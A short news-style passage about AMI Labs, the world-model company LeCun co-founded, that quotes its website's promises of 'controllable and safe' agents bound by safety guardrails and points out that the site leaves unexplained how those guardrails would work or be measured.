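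AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded to build broad world models, plans to apply them in industrial control, robotics and healthcare, among other fields. On its website, the company describes agents that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails" and promises systems that are "controllable and safe". The website does not explain how the guardrails would learn what counts as harm, what the agent would do when no plan satisfied them, or how anyone would measure their failure rate.
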